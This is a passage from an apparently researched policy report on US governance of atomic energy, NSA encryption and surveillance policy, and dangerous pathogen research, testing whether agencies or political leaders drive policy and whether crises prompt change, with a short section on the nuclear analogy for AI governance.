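The committee also had unusual control over legislation. All bills on atomic energy went only to this committee, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise. From 1951 the AEC had to send the committee any plan to share secret atomic data with another country and then wait 30 days, so that Congress had time to block it. Later laws applied similar waiting periods to some contracts and to decisions about secrecy. The committee seldom needed to use this power, because the AEC usually gave way first.

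The main purpose of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was to let private companies own reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC and the White House both submitted proposals, which Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy rewrote into the bill that passed. The Act also required Congress to authorise the AEC's new construction projects, and in 1963 Congress extended this requirement to everything the AEC did. Each year the committee examined the AEC's plans in open and closed hearings, settled most disagreements privately and wrote the authorisation bill, which the full House and Senate rarely changed.

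The power to confirm nominees gave the committee's senators further leverage. Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953, withheld information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. He fought the committee for several years and declined another term in 1958. The senators confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the AEC. McCone later supported its programmes even when they conflicted with President Eisenhower's budget policy.

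The committee originated some policy itself. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, described it as urging a willing but cautious AEC to expand its programmes, and Strauss would not have fought the committee as he did if the AEC had already had what it wanted. The committee and the AEC both favoured nuclear power, however, and one committee member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which of them decided what. Parts of the military also used the committee. Symington was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme. The committee had earlier saved Rickover's first submarine, the *Nautilus*, from the hostility of more senior officers.

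Congress never created another committee like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. When Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a similar one for intelligence, *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a paper in the CIA's files, objected that control of executive departments belonged to the executive branch. The 9/11 Commission revived the idea in 2004, but the Senate left it out of the reforms it adopted that October.

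### The split of 1974 and the end of the committee

The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible both for promoting nuclear power and for regulating its safety. As more reactors opened, critics argued that no agency could do both jobs honestly. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work, and an energy research agency took over its research and weapons work. Congress merged that agency into the Department of Energy three years later.

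Several years of pressure from safety campaigners, together with growing doubts in Congress and even on the Joint Committee, explain this reform better than any crisis does. No reactor accident prompted it, and President Nixon proposed splitting the AEC in June 1973, before the Arab oil embargo that October and India's first nuclear test in May 1974. The embargo made energy research more urgent and may have helped the bill to pass, but it does not explain why Congress separated safety regulation from promotion.

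The same doubts led to the end of the Joint Committee. Its power had depended on its members agreeing about nuclear energy, and by the early 1970s they no longer did. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without the committee's approval, and the members could not agree on how to respond. In 1974 the House gave another committee oversight of civilian nuclear power. Two years later the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the industry. Congress abolished it in August 1977. The AEC's duty to inform Congress has passed to the NRC and the Secretary of Energy. Under the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, they now owe it to the ordinary committees that oversee them.

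### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the country. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had effectively warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

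President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report that October blamed the attitudes of the NRC and the industry more than the equipment. Its proposals had mixed success.

| What the Kemeny Commission recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss | Carter refused. He replaced the chairman, and a 1980 reorganisation gave that post more power over staff and in emergencies |
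| Create an outside committee to watch over nuclear safety | Carter created one by executive order in 1980. It was gone within three years |
| Make approved emergency plans a condition of a reactor's licence | The NRC required plans by a rule of August 1980, as Congress had directed |
| Improve operators' training and control rooms | The NRC ordered changes from 1980, and the industry later began accrediting training programmes |
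| Have the industry set and police its own safety standards | The electricity companies opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 |

Nuclear plant operators announced the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the Kemeny Commission reported on Three Mile Island. They had a strong motive, since another accident at any one plant could close all of them. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. It keeps their reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, which embarrasses a badly run company in front of people whose own businesses its mistakes could harm. INPO also circulates warnings about faults, and such a warning might have helped at Three Mile Island.

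Peer pressure from INPO, the industry's inspection body, was much more effective when a regulator could close the plant. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped to force out senior executives.

The most original institution created in response to the accident was private. Political leaders left the regulator largely unchanged and let its staff write most of the new safety rules.

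### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers on AI often look to this history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and identifies several recurring differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Inspectors can find and count uranium more easily than software. AI is changing faster, and experts disagree about its dangers more than governments disagreed about the bomb after Hiroshima. Another caution in some of the works is that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check what a different policy would have done.

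Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because the differences show which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them. One difference she lists is that private companies dominate AI. In 1946 the government owned almost everything that mattered in atomic energy, so a legal duty on a single agency was enough to keep the Joint Committee informed. A committee on AI with the same legal powers would learn only what the agencies knew, while companies hold most of the important facts.

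### Verdict

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: fails.* The Joint Committee shaped the AEC's programme every year, the White House proposed the 1974 split, and Congress ended the committee on its own initiative. The military may have had more freedom over war plans, which the committee's yearly bills did not cover.

2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: mixed.* Leaders acted within two years of Hiroshima, the Soviet test and Three Mile Island. But the laws of 1954, 1963 and 1974 and the abolition of 1977 did not respond to any sudden harm from atomic energy, even where an unrelated shock happened to come shortly before.

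3. *The interventions change the course: mixed.* The 1946 Act clearly did, because it defeated the War Department's plan. Carter's response to Three Mile Island changed much less. The hydrogen bomb decision created no rule or oversight body and so is not a major decision under the test, but it points both ways, since Truman overruled the AEC and gave the Joint Chiefs what they wanted.

4. *The resulting institutions last: holds.* The AEC survived for 28 years and the Joint Committee for 31, through several changes of party. Carter's safety oversight committee, which rested on an executive order alone, did not last.

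## Encryption and electronic surveillance: the National Security Agency since 1975

Congress had its own expert staff and a legal right to information on atomic energy. It had nothing similar for the NSA, which President Truman created in 1952 with a secret memorandum instead of a statute. Few members of Congress knew much about the agency before 1975. If McCubbins and Schwartz are right about fire alarms, a security agency should have more freedom here than in most fields.

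The NSA's two jobs can conflict, because protecting American communications requires strong encryption, while intercepting foreign ones is easier when encryption is weak. This conflict mattered little while governments were the main users of encryption. From the 1970s, banks and software companies wanted it too, and a product strong enough to protect an American bank's messages could also protect a foreign army's.

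### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, invited proposals for a standard way to encrypt unclassified data. A design by IBM became the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and federal agencies and banks soon adopted it.

Key length is the number of binary digits, or bits, in the secret key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A declassified NSA history records that the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. That allowed about 72 quadrillion keys, 1/256 as many as 64 bits would have allowed. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try them all in about a day. At that price only a rich government was likely to build one. By 1998 a campaign group,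 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

According to the same NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every other kind of attack. The NSA seems to have wanted a standard that nobody could break without enormous computing power, which it had and most of its rivals lacked.

The NSA influenced the standard's key length, the feature that mattered most to its own work, though it did not originate the standard. Neither the White House nor Congress was visibly involved. The Senate Intelligence Committee later investigated and reported in 1978 that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design.

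### The contest over civilian standards

Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016) traces the next major policy to a film. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. A week later the chairman told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). According to Kaplan, Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA, had a large part in writing it. The directive put the NSA's director in charge of security for government computers and telecommunications, including systems that held "sensitive, but unclassified" information.

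NSDD-145 counts as a quiet-period policy because a film, rather than a crisis, prompted it. The president raised the problem and a security official supplied the remedy. Kingdon found the same division of labour in health and transport.

In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a definition of sensitive information broad enough to cover economic and agricultural data. Officials also visited commercial database companies to ask about their foreign customers. The companies, librarians and civil liberties groups complained, and Congress held hearings. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outside complaints, worked this time because the agency had started to deal with outsiders who could object.

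The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed the following January. The act made the Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for the security standards of civilian federal computers, and it limited the NSA to an advisory role.

Congress had moved the legal authority to NIST, but most of the expertise stayed at the NSA, which had far more cryptographers. In March 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum that set up a working group, with three members from each, to review proposed standards before the public saw them. If the group could not agree, the dispute could go to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense and then to the president. An official from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that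 spring that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role in the statute. In 1991 NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures that the NSA had designed.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a telephone scrambler, and the FBI feared that such devices would make wiretaps useless. The NSA offered an alternative based on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of each key for the authorities. Its Clipper chip used an 80-bit key, which made it far stronger than the Data Encryption Standard. Two government offices would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

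The agencies had prepared this plan under George H. W. Bush. Bill Clinton's White House announced it in April 1993, less than three months after he took office. Although Clinton was from the other party, he adopted the plan quickly and changed little, which suggests that he deferred to the agencies.

The government made the chip a voluntary standard in February 1994, although nearly all of the more than 300 public comments opposed it. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow and still encrypt their calls. The NSA had persuaded two administrations to support the plan, but it depended on voluntary purchases, and few private customers bought the devices. Foreign buyers had no reason to want a chip whose keys the US government held.

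### Why the agency lost on exports

Export licensing was a stronger tool than Clipper because companies had to obey it. The State Department classed encryption as a munition and relied on the NSA's technical advice. From 1992 companies could quickly get permission to export ordinary software with 40-bit keys, but stronger products needed individual approval. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions, so the limit also weakened some products sold in the United States. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations broke a 40-bit key in eight days.

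Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's licensing system in 1996 and allowed 56-bit exports if companies promised to develop "key recovery", a looser form of escrow. By the end of 1998 the government had dropped that condition. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a one-time technical review. This change was the NSA's clearest defeat between crises.

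Company lobbying fits the timing best. By 1999 more than 250 of the 435 members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the controls, and the White House announced the new policy that September, before the bill reached a vote. By relaxing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to tighten them later, which the bill would have taken away. But lobbying had failed for years. In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell dropped a similar proposal in return for a letter from Vice President Gore promising to consider alternatives to Clipper. In 1997 the House defence and intelligence committees rewrote another version to tighten controls. By 1999 the industry was much richer, and online shopping had given millions of voters a use for encryption.

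The court cases explain less. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and held that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. The ruling came four months before the White House announcement, but it concerned source code, not the finished products companies wanted to sell. The same court soon agreed to rehear the case, and judges elsewhere had sided with the government. The relaxation for 56-bit products had also come before the ruling. The litigation probably does explain why the rules of 2000 were especially generous to publicly available source code.

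Foreign competition undermined the argument for the controls. A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. If foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, a licence requirement lost American companies sales and gained the NSA little. The agency could reasonably reply that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and that American companies made most of the software. A weak default could therefore remain useful to the NSA even if better products were on sale abroad.

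Foreign products made the controls hard to defend, and the threat of legislation made them risky for the White House to keep. Over several years, and without a crisis, organised companies made it easier for leaders to override the agency, as a crisis did in the earlier numerical example.

The agency also found other ways to read encrypted messages. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken commercial encryption after Clipper failed. One programme for influencing companies' product designs cost about $250 million a year. The documents also indicated that the agency had put a weakness in one method of generating random numbers in a 2006 NIST standard. NIST later withdrew the method. The public rule had changed against the NSA's wishes, but outsiders could not see how much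 of the old policy continued in secret.

### The Church Committee and the 1978 surveillance act

Disclosures of surveillance do not fit neatly into the definition of a crisis, because the surveillance has usually gone on for years. But the public learns of the harm suddenly, so the disclosure counts as the crisis here.

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho, and it soon began investigating the NSA too. The committee revealed that three telegraph companies had given the agency and its predecessor copies of international telegrams since 1945. The NSA had also kept watch lists that included the names of American political activists. In October 1975 Lew Allen became the first NSA director to testify in public.

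The main statute to come out of this was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which created a secret court and required the government to get its permission before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Edward Levi, President Ford's attorney general and the law professor who had helped the atomic scientists in 1945, negotiated the first version with senators. Ford sent it to Congress in March 1976. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored the version that Jimmy Carter signed in October 1978.

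FISA changed the agency's legal position, because the executive branch had long claimed that the president could order such wiretaps alone. But the drafters consulted the intelligence agencies, and the act left most NSA collection abroad outside the court's control. Congress passed it nearly four years after Hersh's report, which is outside the two-year limit, although the act is clearly linked to the scandal. Within two years of the report, Ford had issued an executive order on intelligence activities and the Senate had created a permanent intelligence committee.

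### 11 September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect telephone and internet records in bulk, along with the contents of some international communications, without the warrants that FISA required. Political leaders played a larger part in this decision than the theory of "double government" implies. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Cheney asked what more the NSA could do with more authority. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, described the possibilities, and Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted the order.

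Part of the idea predated the president's order. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Snowden later leaked, describes a 1999 proposal to trace chains of telephone contacts through American numbers. Justice Department lawyers told the agency that FISA did not allow it. The president's order removed this obstacle and went well beyond the proposal.

The Patriot Act, which Bush signed 45 days after the attacks, depended more on existing drafts. The Justice Department sent Congress a proposal about a week after the attacks. Several provisions granted powers that law enforcement officials had sought in the 1990s, some of which Congress had refused in 1996. Congress's main addition was a set of expiry dates, which let members who had little time to read the bill force a later Congress to look at it again.

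In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed part of the secret programme. Rather than end it, Congress later gave the agency a firmer legal basis for much of what it was already doing. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the NSA, urged members to update FISA, and they passed a temporary law in August 2007 and a longer-lasting one in July 2008. Section 702 of the 2008 law allows the NSA to target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one, with the help of American companies and under procedures that the court approves each year. The law also shielded companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier programme.

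### The Snowden disclosures

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that made the telephone company Verizon give the NSA records of all its customers' calls. The newspaper's source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government had relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand business records relevant to an investigation. It had persuaded the surveillance court that the records of nearly every call in the country were relevant.

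Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, proposed the USA FREEDOM Act that October. In December a panel appointed by President Obama recommended leaving the records with the telephone companies or another private body, and Obama chose the companies. The bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate in November 2014. The following May a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section expired on 1 June, and Obama signed the act the next day, three days before the end of the two-year limit.

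The USA FREEDOM Act changed the NSA's course by ending a programme that the agency's leaders had defended in public, but the loss may not have mattered much to them. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had wanted to drop the programme even before the leak, because it was expensive and had found little. The intelligence agencies eventually supported the bill, which left section 702 alone.

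### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 surveillance has nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Reformers have tried for almost two decades to require officials to get a court's approval before searching the section 702 database for an American's information. Intelligence officials argue that a warrant requirement would make the programme less effective. In April 2024 the House rejected the requirement on a tied vote of 212 to 212, and Congress renewed the section for only two years.

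In April 2026 some Republicans refused to support either a five-year or an 18-month renewal. Congress first extended the deadline by ten days, to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). The House then passed a bill with modest changes, including a written justification for each search and up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. Hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Congress instead extended the deadline by another 45 days.

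President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence became a further obstacle to extending Section 702, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power*. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that on 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, published the next day, reported that the practical effect of a lapse was still in dispute. Under the 2008 law, authorisations the court has already approved can continue until they run out. But Broadband Breakfast reported in April that some telephone companies might stop cooperating if the section expired, for fear of lawsuits.

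The expiry date forced Congress to return to the subject even though there had been no new scandal or attack. Members who could not pass the warrant requirement could still block a renewal that lacked it. That gave them power over the agency, although they did not agree on how to use it.

### What became of the other measures

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Data Encryption Standard, 1977 | NIST chose a Belgian design to replace it after an open competition, and withdrew the old standard in 2005 |
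| NSDD-145, 1984 | A 1990 directive replaced it and limited the NSA director's authority to national security systems, where it continues |
| Computer Security Act, 1987 | Congress replaced it in 2002. NIST still sets civilian standards and consults the NSA |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | The government had given up on it by 1996 |
| FISA, 1978 | The court still sits, with more judges and a wider role |
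| Relaxed export rules, 2000 | Still in force, with reviews and reports for some products |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Most of it is permanent, but the broad power over business records lapsed in March 2020 |
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | The ban on bulk collection under the remaining powers survives, as do the court's outside advisers. The NSA shut down the replacement telephone programme in 2019 |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in 2020 that the replacement telephone programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

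### Sivan-Sevilla's 63 policies

*Explaining Policy Change in Governing Digital Technology Risks* (Sivan-Sevilla, 2019) covers many more decisions than a history of one agency can. Sivan-Sevilla collected 63 US federal policies from 1968 to 2018 on criminal investigations, foreign intelligence and cybersecurity. They include statutes, executive orders, presidential directives, agency rules, guidelines and court rulings. He classified each by whether it harmed privacy for the sake of national security, made a compromise between them, or served both. He counted a policy as harming privacy if it reduced people's control over their personal information or their knowledge of who was collecting it, as relaxing a warrant requirement does. He then traced how the policies came about and compared them across the fifty years and the three fields.

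He found that privacy had eroded in favour of national security. *Complementaries and Contradictions* (2019), the article version of the study, reports that people influenced policy by invoking security crises and privacy scandals, and by using new technology to support their case. The range of participants and the openness of the process also affected the result. Companies sometimes supported privacy safeguards and sometimes opposed them.

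This supports a connection between crises and policy change, but not quite the one in the second prediction, because an official can invoke an attack many years later or a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The three categories also describe a policy's effect on privacy, not who drafted it or what the agency wanted beforehand. Some cases are hard to classify, since a law like FISA restricted wiretaps but also gave them a secure legal basis.

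The distinction between security crises and privacy scandals is still useful for understanding the NSA. Leaders gave the agency more power after the attacks of 2001 and limited it after the disclosures of 1974 and 2013. The disclosure of 2005 is the exception. Sivan-Sevilla reviews earlier research that suggests why the limits tend to be weak. Priscilla Regan found in her study of American privacy laws that a small group of advocates faced those who benefited from collecting information, and that the final statute usually contained the least protection possible. Daniel Solove, a law professor, emphasised that legislators and judges defer to security officials during crises.

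A second study in Sivan-Sevilla's thesis covers thirty federal cybersecurity policies from 1996 to 2018. He coded 463 key sentences and found only a loose connection between the policies' alarming language and their measures. Those measures relied on decision-making structures the government had set up early on. Alarming language may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a policy changes anything.

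### The call for new encryption in December 2026

A quantum computer large enough to break much of today's encryption does not yet exist, but spies can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. "Post-quantum" cryptography uses mathematical problems that researchers believe such a machine could not solve. The NSA announced in 2015 that it planned to move to these methods. NIST opened a public competition the next year to choose post-quantum standards and published the first ones in 2024.

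In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order to speed up the change. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the budget office and the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, lead the effort. The NSA is one of several bodies that write guidance. Federal agencies must move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. The NSA later announced measures for national security systems in line with the order.

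On 2 December the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the transition immediately. It said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, and called these discoveries and the quantum threat together "a significant threat". The agency did not name the companies, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, attributed the disclosures to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had published a theoretical finding about post-quantum encryption that week, but an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the warning concerned a different discovery.

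In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in question. Given that assessment and the absence of any known break-in, this report does not treat the disclosures as a crisis. The president's order came before them in any case, and it accelerated work that the NSA and NIST had been doing for a decade.

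In the 1970s the NSA wanted the public to have a shorter encryption key. It now urges stronger encryption, with support from several companies that would once have fought it over exports. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a statement of support. The agency has also lost some of its advantage in expertise, since it learned of the weaknesses it wants fixed from private companies.

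### Verdict

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: mixed.* Security officials devised NSDD-145 and Clipper, and the NSA shaped the key length of a standard that a civilian bureau had begun. But Congress originated the Computer Security Act, and companies and their allies in Congress forced the relaxation of export controls. The NSA's secret work on commercial encryption suggests that the public record understates its influence.

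2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: mixed.* Surveillance law mostly fits, with FISA as a late arrival. Encryption policy does not, because the interventions of 1984, 1988, 1996 and 2026 all came in quiet periods.

3. *The interventions change the course: mixed.* FISA and the USA FREEDOM Act restricted surveillance. The Patriot Act and the law of 2008 largely gave the agencies powers they had asked for or were already using.

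4. *The resulting institutions last: holds.* The surveillance court and the Senate Intelligence Committee have lasted for nearly half a century. Section 215 kept its full powers for more than a decade, through a change of party, and section 702 had been in force for almost 18 years when its renewal stalled in June 2026.

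## Research on dangerous pathogens since 2001

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a civilian research funder, has set most of the routine rules on dangerous pathogens as conditions of its grants, whereas security agencies were central to policy on atomic energy and encryption. NIH issued its guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976, after scientists had called for limits, and Congress never made them law. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and cover all biological hazards (NIH 2026).

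Grant conditions apply only to grant recipients. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins. Privately funded laboratories face few other federal rules.

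### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that kept anthrax, because the rules covered shipments but not possession. Congress had ordered those rules in 1996, after a man with white supremacist links bought plague bacteria by post.

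The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which President Bush signed in June 2002, closed this gap. Anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin, known as a select agent, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI screens people with access, and unregistered possession is a crime. The Justice Department had asked Congress for controls on possession in 1999 without success, so the act gave law enforcement officials something they already wanted, but Congress put two civilian bodies, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, in charge of the system.

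The system is still in force. The departments review the list at least every two years, and an order by President Obama in 2010 led to tighter security for the most dangerous agents. By then the FBI had concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins was authorised to work with anthrax, so a register of laboratories would not have stopped him. The rules also put fairly few limits on which experiments a registered scientist may do.

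### The H5N1 papers

In 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiments that deserved review in advance and proposed an expert board to advise the government. The health department created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year, and NIH administered it. The board could only advise. In 2007 it proposed a federal system for overseeing "dual-use" research, which is legitimate work that somebody could misuse, but the government did not adopt one for five years.

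In late 2011 the public learned that two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The board advised two journals to leave out important details, then changed its advice after the teams revised their papers. In March 2012, while the argument continued, the government issued a dual-use policy requiring agencies to review research they funded on any of 15 agents and toxins if it fell into one of seven categories, most of them similar to Fink's. A second policy in 2014 gave research institutions some of the review work.

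The papers do not count as a crisis in this report because nobody fell ill and no virus escaped, but they did open what Kingdon calls a policy window. Officials from several agencies wrote the policy, following an approach that scientists had set out years before, and Congress passed no legislation.

### The laboratory lapses of 2014

In June 2014 the CDC announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues had believed was dead. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then admitted that it had sent another government laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody became ill, but these near misses happened at some of the country's best-equipped institutions, including the CDC, which helped to run the select agent program.

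That October the health department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes this as research on infectious agents altered to make them more able to cause disease, more transmissible or able to infect more kinds of hosts. None of the accidents had come from such research. Critics of the H5N1 work, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had been calling for limits on it, and the accidents helped them argue that even good laboratories make mistakes.

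The pause went against what NIH wanted. Its director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, had defended the flu research in the *Washington Post* in 2011 as a risk worth taking. OSTP is part of the president's office, so the pause counts as an intervention by political leaders.

The 2014 funding pause was meant to be temporary. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance for a replacement in January 2017, days before Obama left office, and President Trump's health department turned it into a review framework that December. A departmental panel would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. Reason (2025) recounts critics' complaint that these policies never restricted the riskiest experiments. The panel reviewed only the projects NIH referred to it, and NIH referred very few.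 Like the Atomic Energy Commission before 1974, NIH both promoted a field and decided which parts of it needed scrutiny.

### COVID-19 and the law of 2022

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and its origin is still disputed. Many scientists think the virus reached people from an infected animal. Others suspect an accident in Wuhan, where NIH money had supported coronavirus research through an American non-profit. That suspicion, though unproven, badly damaged NIH's standing, especially among Republicans.

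Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The text in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §6627* gives the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) one year to review the policies on enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential and to establish or update a policy of its own. The act also stopped the health department from funding some research in countries of concern. It did not specify which experiments were too dangerous or create a regulator. Congress mostly assigned work to the White House, whereas in 2002 it had put duties directly on every laboratory that held a listed agent.

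OSTP finished its policy in May 2024, more than four months late. The policy combined oversight of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, and gave institutions until 6 May 2025 to prepare. On 5 May, Trump ordered OSTP by executive order to revise or replace it. Two days later, NIH withdrew its notice on implementing the policy, after universities had spent a year preparing for it.

### The ban of 2026

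The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave OSTP 120 days to write the new policy. OSTP took more than 14 months to produce the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026.

The policy prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. If a project could only potentially lead to such an outcome, a single independent review body for the whole government checks that it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules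 can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson observed that most of the seven categories had already appeared in Fink's report. Fink's committee wanted experts to review such work. Trump largely adopted the committee's definitions but refused to fund the work.

According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, the most important conceptual change is that the policy abandons fixed lists and can apply to any biological agent. This covers pathogens nobody thought to list, but makes the policy's limits less clear. Whether a project is banned or only reviewed depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a potential outcome, which the policy defines as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Even Lipsitch, who had long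 wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The suspension continues until agencies issue guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The earlier deadline was 17 November 2026. A Jones Day (2026) newsletter published that day summarised the policy without mentioning any agency guidance, so the 2025 suspension may still have been the main restriction in force.

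Only a statute could extend the ban to all privately funded research, according to the policy itself. PolicySoup's *H.R. 4729* listed a House bill to write the 2025 order into law as still in committee. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would go further than the order in one respect, by establishing an independent board in law. A Senate committee approved it by eight votes to one in 2024, as Biosafety Now's *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* reported, but Congress did not pass it. Paul now chairs that committee, which voted along party lines in August 2026 to hold Fauci in contempt after he refused to answer questions about the pandemic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026).

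### How the measures fared

| Shock | Measure | Legal form | Who wrote it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
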